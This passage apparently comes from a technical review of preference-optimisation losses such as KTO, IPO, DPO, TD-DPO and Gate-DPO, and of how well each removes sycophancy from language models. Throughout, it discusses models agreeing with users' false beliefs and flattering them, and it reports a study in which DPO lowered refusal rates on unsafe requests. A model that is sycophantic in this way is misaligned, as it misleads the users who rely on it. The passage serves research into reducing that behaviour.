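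Raising λ_U does little to help. To give an answer at u = −5 the same weight as one at u = 0, a developer would have to multiply λ_U by about 38, which would also multiply the weight of every other undesirable answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that future versions could use a larger λ for answers on the wrong side of z₀, but they leave the design open.

### When an answer enters the dead zone

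When training starts from the reference model, r is zero for every answer and so is z₀. Every undesirable answer then has u = 0 and gets the largest weight KTO can give it, even if the model already agrees with most users' false beliefs. The dead zone appears only after the policy has moved towards the bad answer. That could happen because other examples reward an agreeable tone, or because a later round of training has made the model more sycophantic and the developer still uses an older checkpoint as the reference.

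The implied reward of a bad answer is also limited, because log-probabilities cannot exceed zero. Answer B starts at −38, so it can gain at most 38 nats. At β = 0.1, u therefore cannot fall below −3.8, where the weight is still about 9% of its maximum. After a more realistic gain of 20 nats, the weight is 42% of its maximum. Long answers can gain more, because their log-probabilities start at minus several hundred. With a larger β, the weight also approaches zero after a smaller gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend values between 0.1 and 1 for smaller models that go straight to KTO without supervised fine-tuning. At β = 0.5, a gain of only 10 nats makes u equal to −5.

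The accurate answer's log-probability has no such limit and can fall indefinitely. If the correction's log-probability in the antibiotics example drops from −42 to −92, its score at β = 0.1 is also −5, and KTO almost stops raising it. But KTO weights the two answers separately, so when one is in the dead zone, it can still train on the other, provided that the other's r has stayed near z₀.

A bad answer can lose most of its weight without becoming more likely. If the policy changes so much elsewhere that z₀ reaches 50 nats, an undesirable answer with r = 0 has u = 5 at β = 0.1, and its weight is again about 0.007β. Its probability is the same as under the reference model, but its KTO score is well below average. This resembles premature satisfaction in DPO.

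Updating the reference model during training should bring r back to near zero and restore the gradient weight of a bad answer that had entered the dead zone, although any drift towards agreement becomes part of the new reference model. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) updates the reference model at fixed intervals, much like TR-DPO's hard updates, and also limits how much each token's probability ratio can affect the loss. The goal was for training on a fixed dataset to match training on newly sampled answers, and it did so on an instruction-following test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

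### The case for ignoring hard examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues regard the dead zone as partly an advantage. Human feedback is noisy, and an answer labelled desirable may have a very negative implied reward because the label is wrong. A loss that gives such examples little weight avoids fitting the errors. They also acknowledge that KTO may underfit by ignoring examples that are hard to learn but necessary. To counter this, they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. At β = 0.01, an undesirable answer 50 nats above z₀ keeps 94% of the maximum weight, compared with 3% at β = 0.1.

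Their main evidence is an experiment comparing standard KTO with a variant whose value function is concave everywhere, as DPO's is, so that badly misjudged answers keep a high weight. They trained a version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with each. With the concave function, the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 43.2, and the score on GSM8K fell from 53.5 to 42.5. DPO scored 44.1 and 40.0, so the shape of the value function seems to account for most of KTO's advantage over DPO on these two tests.

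Other results from the same experiment are less clear. The concave version was within half a point of standard KTO on tests of general knowledge and programming, and 5.4 points better on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. Raising β to 0.5, which makes the curve saturate sooner, cut the GSM8K score to 45.0, as expected if KTO was underfitting. But removing saturation, so that every example had the same weight, reduced the BIG-Bench Hard score to 6.1. Some saturation was therefore useful on this dataset, although none of these tests measures sycophancy.

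KTO has a further advantage when labels conflict. In that case, DPO's optimum can favour the minority's choice if the reference model favours it strongly enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with only two answers and λ_D = λ_U, each KTO update makes the majority's choice more likely relative to the minority's, whatever the reference model favours. The updates therefore favour agreement if most raters prefer it.

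### Why the defence is weaker for sycophancy

A conflict between the policy and a label is evidence that the label is wrong only if the policy is more reliable than the label on that kind of question. A developer trying to remove sycophancy has good reason to think the policy is not more reliable.

Suppose fact-checkers mark 1,000 sycophantic answers as undesirable and mislabel 2% of them. During training, the policy drifts towards agreement on 200 of them. If the mistakes are unrelated to the drift, about 196 of those 200 labels are right. KTO reduces the weight of all 200, so it loses far more good corrections than bad labels.

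The defence of ignoring these examples is much stronger when the labels come from crowdworkers, who may share the user's misconception or like to see a model agree. If a rater wrongly marks an agreeable answer as desirable, KTO gives that label little weight once the policy has moved far enough from the answer, whereas DPO gives such mistakes extra weight.

This distinction fits the advice of Ethayarajh and colleagues, who expect DPO to work better when preference data contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to work better when there is a lot of both. By that standard, DPO, or KTO with a low β, is the better choice for a carefully checked set of factual corrections.

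### IPO and its fixed target

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, behaves in the opposite way on badly misranked pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues designed it to prevent a kind of overfitting in DPO (*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, 2024). Because DPO has no finite optimum on pairs whose labels all agree, it can push the rejected answer's probability towards zero however large β is. With only a few labels per pair, this can happen even if a fifth of all raters would have chosen the rejected answer.

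IPO replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error:

loss = τ × (relative margin − 1/(2τ))²

In IPO, τ corresponds to DPO's β. The target for the relative margin is 1/(2τ), or 5 nats at τ = 0.1. The slope of the loss is 2τ × (relative margin) − 1, and its size is the weight on the pair. This weight is 1 at the start of training and is proportional to the distance from the target. If the relative margin falls to −50 nats, the weight is 11 times its starting value. IPO therefore never loses its training signal on a badly misranked pair. However, a wrong label also does more damage under IPO than under DPO, whose weight can at most double from its starting value.

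IPO's fixed target creates a different problem. At zero loss, the policy margin equals the reference margin plus 1/(2τ). Chen and colleagues prove that the policy then still ranks the pair wrongly if the reference margin was below −1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1, the antibiotics pair would end at +1, just enough to rank it correctly. A pair that starts at −20 would end at −15, where the gradient is zero. With consistent labels, DPO would keep moving such a pair in the right direction, though slowly, whereas IPO would pull the policy back if it went past the target.

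Conflicting labels lower the target. If a share α of raters prefers the accurate answer, the squared error is smallest at a relative margin of (2α − 1)/(2τ). With 60% in favour and τ = 0.1, the target is 1 nat, compared with 4.05 for DPO, and the antibiotics pair would end at −3. A lower τ solves both problems by loosening the tie to the reference model. Correcting a pair that starts at −100 nats would require a τ below 0.005, even with unanimous labels.

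Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems with three or four possible answers, where it stayed close to the reference model as intended while DPO did not. In a small test described in the blog post *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model*, the author made Qwen3-8B more sycophantic, then trained it on 3,074 pairs that favoured honest answers. Sycophancy, on the post's combined measure, fell from 0.467 to 0.281 with IPO and to 0.268 with DPO. Accuracy on plain questions was 0.616 for the original model, 0.466 with IPO and 0.577 with DPO.

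The post attributes the drop in accuracy to IPO's growing gradient, which supposedly drove the margins far past their target. But its figures are inconsistent. In one run with a target of 1, the loss fell to 0.06 while the reported margin was about 40, which would imply a loss of more than 1,500. The loss and margin were probably on different scales. The results are a reason to check accuracy after IPO training, but they do not establish why it fell.

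### Should training skip the hardest pairs?

KTO reduces the weight of hard examples as a consequence of its curve. Two studies from 2025 argue for doing so deliberately in DPO.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, multiply DPO's loss by p^γ, where p = σ(z) is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the chosen answer winning. The factor is close to 1 on correctly ranked pairs and shrinks as the ranking gets worse. The resulting gradient weight is

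β p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p)

With FocalPO's setting of γ = 0.05, the effect is much milder than KTO's. The weight peaks at around z = −2, so mildly misranked pairs still get more weight than correctly ranked ones. At z = −5 the weight is still 0.58β, compared with 0.47β at z = 0. The last factor turns negative only below about z = −20, where the update pushes the policy further towards the rejected answer. At β = 0.01, the setting used for Mistral, that would take a relative margin of −2,000 nats.

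FocalPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7%, and its Arena-Hard score from 33.1% to 34.6%. The gains on Mistral-7B were 1.9 and 0.7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, multiplying the loss by 1 − p to emphasise misranked pairs, and the result was worse than DPO. They conclude that training should concentrate on pairs the model can already rank. However, the reverse factor barely raises the weight of badly misranked pairs, because DPO already weights them near the maximum. It mainly affects correctly ranked pairs, whose weight at z = 2 drops from 0.12β to 0.03β. The worse result may therefore come more from neglecting easy pairs than from learning from hard ones.

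KTO did poorly in the same comparison, with a length-adjusted win rate of 33.1% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. That result is hard to interpret because the highest learning rate Liu and colleagues tried was a fifth of the default Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) remove difficult pairs. They split the dataset in half, train a model with DPO on each half and measure its loss on the other half. After repeating this three times with different splits, they rank the pairs by average loss and keep the easiest ones. They report that keeping half of UltraFeedback gave a win rate 9–16% higher than DPO's on AlpacaEval. The ranking seems to reflect a stable property of the pairs, because in 40 runs with four models and different training subsets, the models learned the same 300 test pairs in much the same order.

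Gao and colleagues' results also bear on the claim that hard examples are often mislabelled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, carefully curated dataset, the loss in performance remained, and they infer that wrong labels were not the main cause. But the test can't rule out that a minority of the labels were wrong, because reversing every label helps only if more than half of them were. If a quarter were wrong, the reversal would leave three-quarters wrong. Hard pairs also did more harm on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling errors, than on the curated data, so mislabelling may well contribute.

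Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. In tests with three sizes of Qwen 2.5, the 3-billion-parameter model performed best with the easiest 64% of the data, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. If the trend continues, there would be little reason to discard hard pairs when training much larger models.

These findings seem to contradict the results for HyPO, which improved on DPO by giving more weight to pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, but the studies define hard pairs differently. HyPO's extra weight depends on the reference model's probabilities. Gao and colleagues' loss depends on the relative margin, so a pair that starts at −50 nats counts as easy if training on other data moves the policy towards the chosen answer. Liu and colleagues blur this distinction when they cite Chen and colleagues' finding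 that DPO rarely corrects wrong rankings, because that finding concerns the policy's probabilities, whereas FocalPO's factor depends on the implicit reward. Training could benefit both from giving more weight to pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly and from dropping pairs that the rest of the data contradicts.

To reduce sycophancy, developers may include a pair because it contradicts the rest of the data. Suppose 95% of a dataset rewards warm, agreeable answers and 5% rewards factual corrections. Models trained on half of this data may become more agreeable and have a high loss on the corrections in the other half. A filter that discards the hardest half could then remove most of the corrections, and AlpacaEval scores would probably not reflect their removal. Developers who want to filter could rank the corrections separately, so that they are compared only with each other.

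### The loss shapes side by side

The table gives each method's gradient weight as a multiple of its weight at the start of training. For DPO, FocalPO and IPO, the score is β (or τ) times the relative margin. For KTO, it is u for an undesirable answer. At β = 0.1, each unit of score corresponds to 10 nats. A negative score means the policy has moved towards the harmful answer. A negative weight pushes the policy back towards the harmful answer.

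| Score | DPO | FocalPO (γ = 0.05) | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.0 | 0.65 | 21 | 0.0002 |
| −5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 11 | 0.03 |
| −2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.25 | −3 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −9 | 0.03 |

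## When the harmful and accurate answers are nearly the same text

When the two answers in a pair are similar, subtracting one gradient from the other cancels much of both, so the pair may barely change the model whatever its gradient weight. What remains can also change the model in ways the developer did not intend.

### What cancels when one word differs

Suppose the accurate answer is "Antibiotics are useless against colds", the harmful one is "Antibiotics are useful against colds", and each word is one token. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so we can subtract one answer's log-probability from the other's token by token.

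Both answers begin with "Antibiotics are". Each of these words follows the same text in both answers, so its gradients cancel exactly, and this pair doesn't directly train the model on how to begin.

At the third word, the network gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the log-probability of "useless" is 1 minus the word's current probability on its own logit, and minus the corresponding token's probability on every other logit. The gradient for "useful" has the same form, so subtracting it from the gradient for "useless" cancels the probabilities and leaves +1 on the logit for "useless" and −1 on the logit for "useful". For a given weight, the gradient on these two logits is therefore the same size however strongly the model favours the harmful word.

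If the model represents the two differing words similarly, as it might with "useless" and "worthless", less of the gradient on their logits may reach the rest of the network. The model computes each logit by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token, so the gradient on the internal state is proportional to the difference between the two tokens' vectors. That difference is small when the vectors are similar.

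The last two words are the same in both answers but follow different text. Suppose "against" has a probability of 0.9 after "useless" and 0.7 after "useful". The update raises its logit by 0.1 after "useless" and lowers it by 0.3 after "useful", because a less certain prediction produces a larger gradient. If the network processes the two contexts alike, the update lowers the logit by a net 0.2, even though the word belongs in both answers.

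In the linear version of DPO that Cai and colleagues analyse, one step from the reference model changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, so the relative margin moves in proportion to the square of that difference's length. If the difference is a tenth as long, the margin moves a hundredth as far.

### Why both probabilities can fall together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one training step does to each answer separately. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. For a small step,

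change in log π(y_w|x) ≈ C × (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π(y_l|x) ≈ C × (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is the learning rate times the gradient weight. The inner product g_w·g_l is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the margin changes by C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But the chosen answer becomes more likely only if the inner product is smaller than ‖g_w‖², and the rejected answer becomes less likely only if it is smaller than ‖g_l‖². The term for this dependence of each answer on the other's gradient is gradient entanglement.

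The numbers below are made up to illustrate the three possible outcomes, with C = 1.

| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w·g_l | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The loss falls in all three rows. In the last row, the harmful answer becomes more likely, and a developer who watches only the loss or the margin would miss this. The second row is more common, because the rejected answer often has the larger gradient. When Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, DPO tended to lower the probabilities of both answers.

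They also examined the effect of where the answers differ. If the answers are single tokens, and training changes only the model's last layer, the inner product is negative, so the chosen token rises in probability and the rejected one falls. When longer answers differ only in the final token, the same holds for that token, but not necessarily for the whole answers. If the difference comes earlier, the differing token still moves the right way, but the shared tokens after it lose probability in the chosen answer, as "against" did in the example. The longer the shared ending, the more probability the chosen answer loses. This result assumes that the shared ending is at least as likely after the chosen word as after the rejected one.

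In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the two answers were "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more likely. When they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", the correct answer's probability fell, and it fell further when both answers also included "based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for some of the words shared by both answers were almost parallel.

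The experiment supports the predicted order but not the exact condition. The inner product stayed below both thresholds even with the longer endings, so the formula predicted that the correct answer would become more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that their small-step approximation may be too loose.

### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities over all possible answers sum to one, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied where the probability goes. They call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls while the training loss improves.

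Their simplest experiment used statements that a model accepts or rejects with one word. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of that probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". Displacement was therefore harmful only when the two answers had similar meanings.

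The proof that single-token answers behave well doesn't rule this out, because Yuan, Zeng and colleagues freeze the model's internal state, whereas Razin and colleagues allow training to change it. The state then moves along the difference between the two tokens' vectors, and every other token gains or loses according to how well its own vector matches that difference. Whatever the vectors for "No" and "Never" have in common cancels, presumably including much of what makes both words negative, so the remainder can point towards "Yes".

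*From r to Q* (2024) offers a more reassuring explanation for the falling probability of chosen answers. Developers often fine-tune a model on these answers before DPO, which raises their probabilities, so some decline afterwards is expected. When that first stage was skipped, the implicit reward of the chosen answers showed little trend. But Razin and colleagues report a similar decline in base models without this fine-tuning, so it cannot be the whole cause.

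They then tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and a reward model ranked those. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

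The same could plausibly happen with sycophancy. If a model already corrects most users, two sampled answers will often both be corrections that differ mainly in tone. Training the model to prefer the gentler one might make it more likely to agree with users who are wrong, although Razin and colleagues did not test this.

Counting shared words is a poor way to find the dangerous pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute displacement to similar answers but measure similarity differently. To compute their CHES score, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. The score has the same form as the condition for entanglement, with internal vectors in place of gradients. On subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs,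 a higher CHES score always accompanied a larger fall in the chosen answers' probability. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall.

Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen answers to the DPO loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) likewise reports that a supervised term largely suppressed the decline in the chosen answers' probability, though the paper did not test the same loss without the term.

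The supervised term has a drawback of its own. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that at β = 0.1 and a supervised weight of 1, it pushes on the chosen answer at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. The mixture cannot fall to zero, so the loss cannot keep improving just because the rejected answer becomes less likely. They prove that, for a single pair, the chosen answer keeps at least a fixed share of its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step.

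Another approach changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR with DPO and with its own method, SquaredPO. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.99% became even less likely in the second pass under DPO, compared with 10.91% under SquaredPO.

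### When a model trains on its own answers

Self-rewarding training tends to make the two answers more alike over time. A model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO on its best and worst ones. The improved model then repeats the process, and its worst answers improve along with its best.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tracked chosen and rejected answers in Llama 3.1 8B over four training rounds. The gap between the scores GPT-4o-mini gave the two answers shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of them grew more similar. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the gradient vanish, and prove that the difference between the two answers' gradients is at most a constant times the distance between their representations.

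That proof treats text as continuous, but answers are made of separate tokens. As the one-word example showed, two answers that differ in a single token still produce a gradient of fixed size on the logits. The results also suggest that the signal weakens rather than collapses. Self-rewarding training raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate in every round, from 11.0% after the first to 19.7% after the fourth, although its Arena-Hard score fell from 9.4 to 8.8 in the last round.

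*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the related point that DPO learns little from a dataset whose chosen and rejected answers come from nearly the same distribution. Individual pairs may still produce large gradients, but these point in inconsistent directions and largely cancel across the dataset.

To restore the contrast, Wang and colleagues use the original model's worst answer as the rejected one whenever it scores below the current model's worst. They also train a temporary, more advanced model and use its best answer as the chosen one if it scores above the current model's best. They ran two rounds instead of four to equalise compute, and the AlpacaEval win rate reached 29.4% and the Arena-Hard score 14.6. The gain was much smaller for Llama 3.1 70B, whose win rate rose from 32.9% to 33.7%.

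Most of the improvement came from the older rejected answers, which alone produced a win rate of 29.1% after four rounds. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen answers usually matters more than that of the rejected ones, so self-rewarding training may be an exception. These changes don't correct the model's judgement, so if it scores agreement highly, a sharper contrast between chosen and rejected answers would probably make it more sycophantic.

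### Putting the weight on the words that differ

Similar answers can also make better training data. *DCRM* (2025) rates a pair of answers by dividing their difference in reward by a measure of how much they differ in wording and probability. A high rating means that most of the difference between the answers is what the developer wants to teach. By this standard, "useless" and "useful" make an excellent pair, whereas a long correction and a short agreement make a worse one because they also teach the model about length and tone.

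*TD-DPO* applies this idea to sycophancy in Chinese-language therapy dialogues with autistic children. The child makes a factual mistake or evades the question, and the model should neither praise the mistake nor follow the change of subject. GPT-4.1 edited the model's sycophantic replies as little as possible to make them good, and edited its good replies to make them sycophantic. After an expert removed unsuitable pairs, 912 remained for training and 182 for testing. The answers averaged 13 to 17 characters, and the training pairs were 37% similar by edit distance, so many of the pairs differed by far more than one word.

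The method weights each token of the rejected answer separately in the DPO loss. Tokens that differ from the chosen answer count double, and shared tokens count half. The chosen answer keeps its normal weights. The gradients on a shared opening therefore no longer cancel, because the chosen answer pushes the opening's probability up with a weight of 1 and the rejected answer pushes it down with a weight of 0.5. The remaining upward push works like a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on the shared text.

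The table shows the percentage of test replies that GPT-4.1 judged not to be sycophantic.

| Model | Fine-tuned on therapy dialogues | After DPO | After TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Chinese-8B | 61.0 | 78.6 | 88.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 63.7 | 79.7 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 86.8 | 92.3 |

A human expert's ratings gave the same order. With DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, OTPO, another token-weighting method, scored half a point higher than TD-DPO on Qwen.

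Plain DPO evidently had enough signal on these pairs, since it changed the differing tokens by about as much as TD-DPO did. But it also changed the shared tokens more. Its replies on the test set averaged 17.8 tokens, compared with 7.8 for TD-DPO, and repeated themselves far more often. DPO also made the Qwen model less likely to stop at the end of a good answer.

Asking GPT-4.1 for minimal edits helped all five preference methods in the comparison. It raised the share of non-sycophantic replies from 84.1% to 86.8% with DPO and from 87.9% to 92.3% with TD-DPO. This is good evidence against a general rule of avoiding similar pairs. The result seems to depend on whether the few words that differ also separate a correction from an endorsement, and in the refusal experiment they usually did not.

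Removing the shared tokens' gradients from both answers worked less well, reaching 87.9% on Qwen. Applying the weights to the chosen answer instead of the rejected one reached only 80.8% and produced more repetition. TD-DPO also led on a separate test of whether models accept correct suggestions from users and reject wrong ones, but by a smaller margin, with 73.5% accuracy compared with 70.8% for DPO. This smaller gain may be a better guide to how the method would perform elsewhere, because the main test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs.

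### When the opening phrase absorbs the training

A sycophantic answer often starts with a phrase that the accurate one lacks, such as "You are absolutely right". The gradients from the two answers don't cancel on that phrase, so the model can reduce its loss by dropping it while still agreeing with the user.

Ling, Kong and colleagues found this problem in a method that trains only on bad answers (*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, 2026). To collect bad answers, they added an instruction such as "You are a sycophantic assistant" to 400 prompts and recorded each model's replies. They then removed the instruction and trained each model to make those replies less likely. With standard negative preference optimisation, which lowers the probability of a whole answer, the first few tokens contributed a disproportionate share of the gradient.

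The position-aware version, p-NPO, uses a weighted average of the tokens' log-probabilities. The first token has a weight of 0.05, the next fourteen 0.1, and all later tokens 1. The loss uses no reference model, and with its margin set to zero, its gradient weight is largest when the bad answer is most likely, so it avoids both premature satisfaction and KTO's dead zone.

Ling and colleagues measured how often a model chose the answer that matched the user's stated view. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate fell from 98.6% to 50.4% on questions about language research, from 77.7% to 53.4% on politics, and from 94.8% to 43.2% on philosophy, which was not in the training data. The fall averaged 41.4 percentage points for Llama but 13.4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by about 0.2 points in both models.

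Most of this came from training on the bad answers, and little from the position weights. SimNPO, the same method with equal weights, averaged 49.8% on Llama and 79.2% on Qwen, compared with 49.0% and 77.5% for p-NPO. Doubling the weight of the opening tokens changed the results in the expected direction, making them worse by 3.8 points on Llama and 2.6 on Qwen. But the opening phrase explains only a small part of what remained.

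DPO barely changed the rates in this study, although it substantially reduced sycophancy in the therapy dialogues. The two tests measure different things. Many of Ling and colleagues' questions are matters of opinion, so agreeing with the user is not necessarily an error. On language research and politics, random answers would match the user's view about half the time, so a fall to around 50% shows that the user's view no longer sways the model much, but not that its answers are more accurate.

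### Rejected answers that are already unlikely

Training can also push too hard on a rejected answer that the model would almost never produce. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) addresses this problem. Summaries that present its method as a remedy for high-probability rejected answers are wrong.

When training lowers the logit of an unlikely token, it also raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely token therefore gains most, at the expense of less likely alternatives, which is known as the squeezing effect. At the first word where the two answers differ, the chosen answer's gradient cancels this effect, because both predictions follow the same text. After that word, the contexts differ and the cancellation is only partial.

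In a DPO run with Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.9 nats and that of the rejected answers by 26.4, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.9. This shift of probability toward outputs that are already likely is called squeezing. If the model's most likely reply to a false belief is agreement, squeezing could make the model more sycophantic even though every rejected answer in the data is sycophantic.

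Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. The agreeable answer to the antibiotics prompt has an average log-probability of −2 per token, so s is 0.135 and the gate is 0.85. Training can still lower the answer's probability at close to full strength. If the answer's total log-probability falls from −38 to −57, s drops to 0.05 and the gate to 0.08, and training nearly stops lowering it.

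The gate also delays saturation. Suppose the correction's probability is unchanged when the rejected answer has become 19 nats less likely than at the start. At β = 0.1, plain DPO's weight would have fallen to 0.13 of its maximum. Gate-DPO counts less than a tenth of that 19-nat drop, so its weight is still 0.46, and the gradient raising the correction's probability is more than three times as large as under DPO.

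With the gate, the chosen answers on Pythia-410M gained about 1.2 nats instead of losing 11.9. The margin between chosen and rejected answers grew by about 8.5 nats instead of 14.5, and unrelated answers lost between 1.4 and 3.9 nats instead of 27.6. These results are most relevant to sycophancy when the rejected answers come from another model or from a writer told to flatter, since the model in training may already assign such text a low probability. Lowering that probability further would do little to change how the model itself expresses agreement.

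## When raters or the reward model cannot tell the two answers apart

Changing the loss function changes how strongly a model learns from a label, but it cannot make the label more informative. If raters split evenly between two answers, or a reward model gives both the same score, the comparison contains no information about which is accurate. In this case, DPO's signal does vanish at the start of training.

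### The average push when raters disagree

Suppose a share p of raters prefers the correction in the antibiotics example, and the dataset contains both kinds of label in that proportion. Let z be β times the relative margin, counted in the correction's favour. The loss is −log σ(z) when a label favours the correction and −log σ(−z) when it favours agreement, so

average loss = −p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z)

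The slope of the first term is −p(1 − σ(z)) and the slope of the second is (1 − p)σ(z). Together they come to σ(z) − p. Training moves against the slope, so the average push towards the correction is

p − σ(z)

multiplied, as before, by β and by the difference between the two answers' gradients.

At the first step, z is 0 and the push is p − 0.5, where p is the share of raters who prefer the correction. If all of them do, the push is the usual 0.5. If 55% do, it is 0.05, a tenth as much. It is zero for an even split, and if fewer than half prefer the correction, it changes sign and trains the model to agree. The table shows the push as a fraction of β, with β = 0.1.

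| Raters who prefer the correction | At the start | After the policy has moved 10 nats towards the correction | After it has moved 10 nats towards agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 55% | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.23 | 0.23 |
| 40% | −0.10 | −0.33 | 0.13 |

Evenly split labels don't push the model either way at first. But if other pairs teach it to correct users, these labels pull it back towards the reference model's margin, as the fourth row shows.

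Logged gradient weights would not show the problem, because each label still starts at half weight. If 55% of raters prefer one answer and each independent label contributes +0.5 or −0.5, it takes about 100 labels for the average contribution to be as large as its standard error, and about 400 for it to be twice as large.

Other losses that treat the two labels symmetrically have the same problem. If training starts from the reference model and the labels are evenly split, their gradients cancel. HyPO, which clips the reference margin, would still push the model if the reference model favoured agreement, but only towards giving both answers equal probability. If the reference model favoured the correction, HyPO would push towards agreement.

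### Why raters favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human raters reward sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and closeness to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these features. The regression predicted the choice correctly on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

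Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. A bias of that size would lower p from 0.5 to 0.44 on an otherwise even pair. On a pair like the antibiotics one, truthfulness and agreement favour different answers, so the net effect could raise or lower p.

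The results were also mixed when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, with some forms of sycophancy increasing and others decreasing. Human raters and reward models usually, but not reliably, preferred a truthful answer to a well-written sycophantic one.

Unlike the earlier analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. An AI grader assessed 41,783 examples from three datasets, judging how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. On a separate set of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority verdict of three human labellers 92% of the time.

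| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer when the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Pairs of equally agreeable answers are the most common kind in every dataset, and choosing between them does not directly reward agreeing. When the answers differ, raters tend to prefer the more agreeable one, but much of that preference is legitimate. For instance, when the user's factual claim was true in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by over 14 percentage points.

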